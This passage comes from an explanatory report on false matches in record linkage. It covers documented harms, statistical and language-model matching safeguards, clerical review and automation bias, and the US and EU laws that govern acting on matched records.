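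The false discovery rate was therefore between 7.6% and 9.9%, depending on how many of the undetermined links were wrong. If 7.6% held for all the links, about 2,100 would be wrong. But the checked links came from public reports on particular kinds of shootings, such as mass shootings, police shootings and those in which children or teenagers died, so they were not a random sample. The records of two adults shot separately in one large city on the same day might differ only in zip code, so the error rate could be higher for such deaths.

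The four fields also describe the incident rather than the victim. If three people died in one shooting, their records would agree on every field, and the program could link the right incident but the wrong person, which is the same problem that arises with co-defendants. The study can't show the false match rate or how many true matches the program missed, because the researchers checked only pairs it had linked.

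### Lost land and demolished houses

The documented harms come from ordinary paperwork, and none of the accounts mentions a language model. *Brewen v. Leachman*, a Missouri decision, recounts the earlier case of Lockhart, who bought two adjoining parcels in 1972. He later received one tax bill a year and paid it, wrongly believing that the county had combined the parcels. The other parcel went to a tax sale, and in 1982 an appeals court upheld the new owner's title.

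Officials' explanations need checking too. In a case before the Court of Appeals of Mississippi (2025), a county clerk said a mapping error had placed a home on the wrong parcel, so the owner never received notice of a tax sale. The court pointed out that the clerk's unsworn, one-paragraph statement did not explain how the clerk knew this.

In Pontiac, Michigan, contractors hired by the state to demolish 398 Edison Street knocked down number 404 first. Good Morning America, citing the police report, said the house they were looking for had the number 390 on it. Coordinates or a parcel map could have identified the right house regardless of the number on the door.

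The city of Atlanta demolished a man's house on Lawton Street after sending its warnings to Lawton Avenue, more than a mile away in another zip code. According to TheBlaze, the local station WSB-TV found that certified letters had come back undelivered. The owner had been paying an annual fee to list the house on the city's register of vacant properties, and said the register had the correct address. The city later sought to foreclose on the land to recover the demolition cost.

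## Which safeguards catch a wrong match before it does harm?

Letters returned to the city of Atlanta suggested that it had a wrong address, but the demolition went ahead. A safeguard has to expose a doubtful link and keep anyone from acting on it until someone has settled the doubt. Researchers have tested several ways of exposing doubtful links, mostly with statistical linkage or small trained models and sometimes with large language models. Laws deal mainly with the delay before action, and there is far less evidence of how many false matches these laws stop.

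### A threshold set on local labels

An agency can choose the share of false links it will tolerate, then look for the lowest match score that stays within that limit. This requires a random sample of its own record pairs, each correctly labelled as a match or a non-match. Suppose the agency wants at most 1% of its links to be false, and its labelled sample gives these results.

| Minimum score | Links in the sample | False links | Observed share | Upper limit, allowing for chance |
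|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,200 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 1,400 | 10 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.50 | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% | 5.3% |

The agency starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it only while the upper limit stays at or below 1%. It therefore stays at 0.99, even though the observed share at 0.95 also looks acceptable. This keeps only 1,195 true links, compared with 1,910 at 0.50.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies much the same procedure to models that answer questions. Its method has not been shown to work for matching records. Any such guarantee also fails if later cases differ from the labelled ones.

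The labels have to be local because linkage scores can be accurate in one set of files and far off in another. Dasanaike found that the probabilities from statistical linkage were well calibrated on the North Carolina voters. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* found that Splink's probabilities were far off on 50,000 historical records of people whose identities were known. Among pairs to which Splink gave an average 15% chance of being a match, about 73% were true matches. A 50% threshold copied from the voter files would have split many people's records in the historical data. In other files the scores could be too high, and the copied threshold would let in false matches.

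An agency can use labelled data to correct the match probabilities, but Dasanaike points out that this recalibration does not change which records are matched. It works as a safeguard only if the agency also moves the match threshold or has someone review the doubtful pairs.

The best test with language models comes from Han and colleagues, who had found that models accept more false matches as a cluster grows. They wanted to let a model see up to 16 records from a cluster while keeping precision at least as high as when it saw only one. Using 80 groups of French companies with confusable names, they chose a threshold for each model on 64 groups and tested it on the other 16, rotating which groups were held out.

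For five of the six models, recall rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, with no detectable loss of precision. The sixth model's recall hardly changed. But the test was too small to rule out a loss of precision, which could have been as large as 10.3 percentage points for one model. The threshold was also meant only to preserve the precision achieved with a single record, which was between 70% and 89%, so 11% to 30% of the linked pairs were still false. An agency that needed 99% precision would have to set a much stricter threshold, and some models might then find almost no matches.

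The same study also tested two remedies described earlier, the warning to check for a different company and the rechecks of growing clusters, but neither reliably helped. A stricter rule for removing suspicious records during the rechecks changed precision by at most 0.4 points. Showing only the last four records of a cluster lowered Qwen2.5-32B's false match rate only from 36.8% to 29.9%.

### Vetoes for conflicting identifiers

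A veto can stop a false match that scores too high for a threshold to catch, such as the match between the two Khalid Mehmoods. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, the program sets the chance of a match to zero if both records have a chosen identifier and the two values are too different. The rule sits outside the matcher, so agreement on other fields can't override it.

The paper tested vetoes with small trained matchers. Adding vetoes to its stricter thresholds for sparse records raised cluster purity from 53.1% to 84.4% for restaurants and from 86.1% to 89.7% for songs. On three of the other four collections, purity fell by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

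Vetoes also split true matches when an identifier contains a mistake. If 2% of ID numbers have a typing error, a veto that requires exact agreement rejects about 4% of the true matches in which both records have a number. Allowing one wrong digit would keep most of these matches, but it would also let through the kind of error that attaches a dead person's record to a living person's Social Security number. A veto also cannot stop a false match when one record lacks the number, or when someone has already copied the wrong number into the file.

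A related rule lets each record link to only one other. When Dasanaike added it to EnsembleLink, accuracy on the voter records fell only from 98.04% to 98.00%. The rule is unsuitable where several records correctly match the same one, such as different spellings of a town's name.

### Letting the matcher answer "cannot tell"

The OpenSanctions prompt allowed only two answers, "positive" and "negative". A third answer would let a model leave a pair undecided when the records contain too little information, as with two John Smiths and no birth date. In the earlier test on transport researchers, two Claude models each used a third answer for about a quarter of the borderline pairs.

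There is good general evidence that skipping the least certain cases improves accuracy on the rest. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) ranked language models' answers by confidence and found that the more low-confidence answers the models skipped, the more accurate the remaining ones were. The size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. Because models are often certain about false matches, an agency can't rely on them to choose the third answer whenever they should.

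Fixed rules can send a pair to this third outcome too. *Entity Resolution in Practice* describes a gate that rejects pairs sharing too few filled-in fields for any matcher to be reliable. Its sample specification for restaurants also sends pairs to "review" if they have one conflict and agree on at least two fields of "high" importance. But the printed excerpt lists only one high-importance field, the address. If the full version does the same and the program applies the rule literally, no pair would reach review. Anyone who reads the specification can find that mistake, which would be much harder if the rule existed only inside a trained model.

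Some companies have dropped manual checks. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (2026) describes an Indian business that uses a language model to compare names when it checks new customers' identities. The business used to send ambiguous cases to an outside company for manual checks, but it stopped because the model's precision was 99.95%. It now saves more than $500,000 a year.

That precision may depend on how many applicants are honest. Suppose 98% of the compared pairs of names belong to the same person and the model finds 99% of those. A precision of 99.95% then means the model wrongly accepts about 2.4% of the pairs that belong to different people. If only 1% of pairs were true matches, as in a watchlist search, about 71% of the same model's links would be false. The business resolves missed matches through customer service, but someone who gets through on another person's document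 has no reason to complain.

### Combining a statistical score with a language model

In older human-machine systems, programs discarded the obvious non-matches and people reviewed the most uncertain pairs, according to Fu and colleagues. *LLM-Assisted Record Linkage* (2025) describes a newer design for official statistics that gives many of those uncertain pairs to an open language model. The ordinary statistical model still scores pairs, the language model judges only the ambiguous ones, and Bayes' rule combines the two results. The aim is to reduce clerical review, particularly when records contain free text that spelling comparisons handle badly.

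Selecting pairs this way also makes the cost manageable. *Entity Resolution in Practice* reports that a large commercial model costs about $450 per million pairs. In the earlier example of two files with a million records each, judging all trillion pairs would cost $450 million at that rate, while judging only the 1.2 million pairs that the statistical model left for review would cost about $540.

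Bayes' rule needs to know how often the language model answers "same" for each kind of pair:

odds after the answer = odds before × (share of true matches it calls "same" / share of non-matches it calls "same")

Suppose the statistical score gives a pair a 60% chance of being a match, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. On a labelled sample, the language model answers "same" for 90% of true matches and 15% of non-matches. If it answers "same" for this pair, the odds are multiplied by 0.90/0.15, or 6, which makes them 9 to 1 and raises the chance of a match to 90%. An answer of "different" would multiply the odds by 0.10/0.85 and lower the chance to 15%.

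This calculation is right only if the language model adds evidence not already counted in the statistical score. Suppose the agency has 1,000 pairs with a 60% score, all of which agree on an unusual name. The shared name accounts for much of that score, and it also leads the language model to answer "same". Most non-matches in the labelled sample had different names, so the model rejected them easily. It is much more likely to accept the non-matches among these 1,000 pairs.

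| | True matches | Non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a 60% score | 600 | 400 |
| Share the language model calls "same" | 95% | 76% |
| Pairs it calls "same" | 570 | 304 |

Of the 874 pairs that the model labels "same", 65% are true matches. The formula gave 90%, so the agency would expect about one false link in ten but get more than one in three. The agency has counted the shared name twice, much as a classical program does when it adds separate weights for two connected fields.

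The agency can avoid this by measuring the language model's error rates separately for each group of pairs with similar scores and patterns of agreement. It can also give the language model only the fields that the statistical model hasn't used, such as notes or a job description. *LLM-Assisted Record Linkage* reports in its abstract that the combined design can significantly reduce manual effort. False matches could rise or fall as manual work decreases, so an agency would still have to count them.

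### What people can add

Clerical review is the usual fallback, and researchers also judge matching programs against it. Reviewers can use information that a program doesn't have, such as an old address history or a telephone call. But they also make mistakes, and *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* says these are likely to be more common on ambiguous records, the ones agencies most want people to check. However, the paper's simulation assumes that reviewers are always right.

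Having two people check each pair helps only with some errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed links are false, and each reviewer catches 80% of those. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about two. But if ten of the 50 pairs lack the one field that would distinguish the two people, both reviewers will miss all ten and agree that the links are correct.

Reviewers can also rely on the same source as the data they are checking. In *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (2026), a study of company records, one person with AI assistance checked 137 pairs, agreed with the existing labels on 136 and could not decide the other. For 107 of the pairs, the only evidence cited came from the register behind the Legal Entity Identifier, an international company number. If that register had merged two companies by mistake, a reviewer who looked nowhere else would probably have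 confirmed the error.

In the same study, the reviewer did not initially see the matching program's answers. This is a sensible precaution against deference, the habit of approving whatever a machine suggests. Suppose a reviewer working unaided catches 40 of the 50 false links. If the same reviewer sees the program's suggestions first and accepts half of them without checking, they will catch only about 20, and the agency's records will still show that a person approved the other 30.

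It is still unclear how strongly reviewers defer to a language model's matches. The OpenSanctions models had to write a brief explanation with each answer, and a fluent explanation might make reviewers defer more. An agency could measure this by mixing known false matches into the review queue, showing the model's suggestion for half of them, and comparing how many reviewers catch in each half.

Workload limits these safeguards. The 50,000 historical records in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* produced 478,307 candidate pairs. The paper's framework divides such pairs into ten score bands, then subdivides them by which fields agree, gender, and how ambiguous the records are. It samples more heavily from groups where errors matter most or the answer is least clear.

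It measures ambiguity with two numbers. "Matchability" is the chance that a record has any match among its candidates, and "perplexity" is the effective number of plausible candidates if a match exists. For the John Smith in Leeds with ten equally likely candidates, matchability would be about 41% and perplexity 10. In the historical data, 16,716 records had a likely match and essentially one candidate, while 293 had about 77 plausible candidates on average.

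The researchers compared a full design with a cheaper one.

| | Full design | Budget design |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs reviewed | 109,479 (23%) | 34,263 (7%) |
| Hours of work at two minutes a pair | 3,650 | 1,140 |
| Error in the estimated share of true matches, all pairs | 4.2 points | 9.3 points |
| Same, for the highest-scoring tenth | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| Same, for the fifth band, where 27% were true matches | 11.4 points | 23.3 points |

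Either design would work for an agency that only wants to check the links it accepts automatically, but neither gives reliable estimates for the pairs in the middle. The overall error was almost identical in all five runs, at 4.2 to 4.3 points for the full design. Random sampling error would vary more than that, so the method seems to be biased, although the paper describes its estimates as unbiased.

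The framework's most useful idea may be that a review's purpose should determine how much error is acceptable. Under the framework, error should be very low when staff check a database for duplicates, and low in comparisons between ethnic groups. Much more error is acceptable when reviewers only label examples to train a matcher. For pairs near the threshold, the paper suggests being strict about false matches and lenient about missed ones.

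### Links that can be traced and undone

Some false matches will pass every check, so an agency needs a way to find and reverse them. OpenSanctions logs each analyst's judgement under the relevant entity, and analysts can reopen the judgement when new evidence arrives. A usable log would also keep the original records, the match score, the version of the model and its instructions, and a list of everyone who received the linked profile.

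Links are harder to trace when a language model judges a whole cluster at once. Han and colleagues note that comparing records one at a time, with a fixed rule for combining the answers, ties each decision to a particular record. In their test, this took 2.8 to 9.4 model calls per record, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for judging whole clusters.

Contradictions in the log can point to errors, as in TransClean. In *Learning from unknown-unknowns*, Okayama, Ito and Morishima (2026) look for contradictions among three records to find cases where a language model was confident but wrong.

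### What the law requires before action

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers matching that US federal agencies use to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover payments. An agency may not stop or reduce someone's payment because of a match until it has independently verified the information. It must also first send the person notice of its findings and allow time to contest them, normally 30 days, though another law may set a different period.

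The act lets an agency's data integrity board waive independent verification for certain information about benefit payments if the board has high confidence in the data. The agency can also take action sooner if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

For income and assets, the act requires staff to verify the amount, whether the person really had access to it, and when. A similar rule in Australia would have exposed Robodebt's averaging. It protects less reliably against false matches, because staff could confirm that the wages were paid without confirming who earned them. Staff also need to check against a source that didn't get its information from the match, unlike the Social Security entries that came from SAVE.

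Private reports fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires the companies that compile them to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A single false match doesn't automatically break the law, because the procedures only have to be reasonable. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, which gives them a chance to object. A landlord only has to give notice of the refusal, by which time the flat may have gone to someone else. After a dispute, the reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate.

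In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued an advisory opinion that matching records by name alone does not meet the accuracy standard. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute did not change, and the people who sued TransUnion over its name-only sanctions alerts had relied on the statute before the opinion existed. But companies no longer have an explicit warning against name-only matching. That warning was mathematically sound, because records that share a common name have only a 0.2% chance of being a match, as shown earlier.

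In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate for its purpose. People can have errors corrected, and the organisation must normally pass the correction on to everyone who received the data. A person who disputes an entry can also ask the organisation to restrict its use while it checks the entry. For a falsely merged profile, these duties matter more than the accuracy rule because they extend to the copies that other recipients hold.

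The GDPR generally prohibits basing decisions with serious effects solely on automated processing, unless a contract, a law or the person's consent allows it. When a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a match score that a bank follows almost every time, and having a clerk approve every match without looking would not obviously change that. Police data come under a separate EU directive.

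The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These systems must be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of "automation bias", the act's term for deferring to a machine. The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the act. The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as law enforcement and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products. The delay came partly because technical standards were late, and only one, on quality management, had appeared by October.

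Even in high-risk areas, the act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome. Its preamble gives detecting duplicate applications and linking data to other sources as examples. A program that only shows a caseworker two files might qualify, but that would be hard to argue for a program whose matches stop payments. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption.

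### Which error each measure can catch

The safeguards cover for one another's gaps only if they rely on different evidence.

| Measure | False matches it can catch | False matches it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on local labels | Those with low scores | Those with high scores, or in data unlike the sample | Missed matches |
| Identifier veto | Those with conflicting numbers | Those with a missing or wrongly copied number | Matches lost to typing errors |
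| "Cannot tell" answer | Those with too little evidence | Those where the model is wrongly certain | More cases to review |
| Second model | Those that new evidence contradicts | Those where both models use the same misleading evidence | False certainty |
| Clerical review | Those that context can expose | Those the reviewer can't distinguish or approves unchecked | Staff time |
| Notice before action | Those the person can disprove | Those where the person never gets or understands the letter | Delay |
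| Traceable links | Any that someone later reports | Those that nobody notices | Storage and upkeep |

A strict match threshold is nearly useless for a father and son who share a name and address, because almost all their details agree, but a rule that rejects matches with conflicting birth dates would separate them. When two strangers' records are sparse and have no birth dates to compare, allowing the model to answer "cannot tell" is the better protection. Notifying the person concerned happens late in the process, but that person is certain to know whether a detail in the linked record, such as a move to Spain, is true of them.

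### How much error an action can bear

Under Benjamin Tepping's rule of least expected harm, the tolerable share of false links depends on what happens next. Let r be how many times worse it is to act against the wrong person than to leave the right one alone. Acting does less expected harm than waiting only if the chance that the link is false is below

1 / (1 + r)

The values of r below are illustrations. Choosing them is a moral and political judgement that no matching program can supply.

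| Action | r | Highest tolerable chance that the link is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a query letter | 1 | 50% |
| Suspending a benefit | 19 | 5% |
| Refusing a tenancy | 99 | 1% |
| Making an arrest | 999 | 0.1% |

The limit applies to each link, not just to the average. If 900 links each have a 0.1% chance of being false and another 100 have a 9.1% chance, the average is 1%. A landlord with a limit of 1% should still not act on the second group.

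Suppose a program checks 100,000 people, 100 of whom are on a list, and finds 95 of them. If a hit leads only to a letter, the program could be allowed to wrongly flag 95 of the other 99,900 people, or about 1 in 1,050. If a hit leads straight to an arrest, it could be allowed to wrongly flag only about one in a million people who are not on the list. In the earlier example of a million warrants, a search by first name, common surname and birth date returned a false hit for about 1 in 125 innocent people. On those assumptions, such a hit would not justify even a letter without another matching detail. An arrest would need much stronger evidence, such as fingerprints taken on the spot and compared with the right person's file.

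An agency can start with a mild action and use the reply to decide whether to take a harsher one, but silence is weak evidence that a match is correct. Suppose the agency writes to 1,000 people, 400 of whom are false matches, and none of the correctly matched people reply. If only 5% of the false matches fail to reply, they make up about 3% of the people who stay silent. If 40% fail to reply, perhaps because the letter looks like a scam or goes to an old address, they make up 21%. That is four times the table's limit for suspending a benefit, so the agency would need to telephone people or check payroll records before stopping anyone's benefit.
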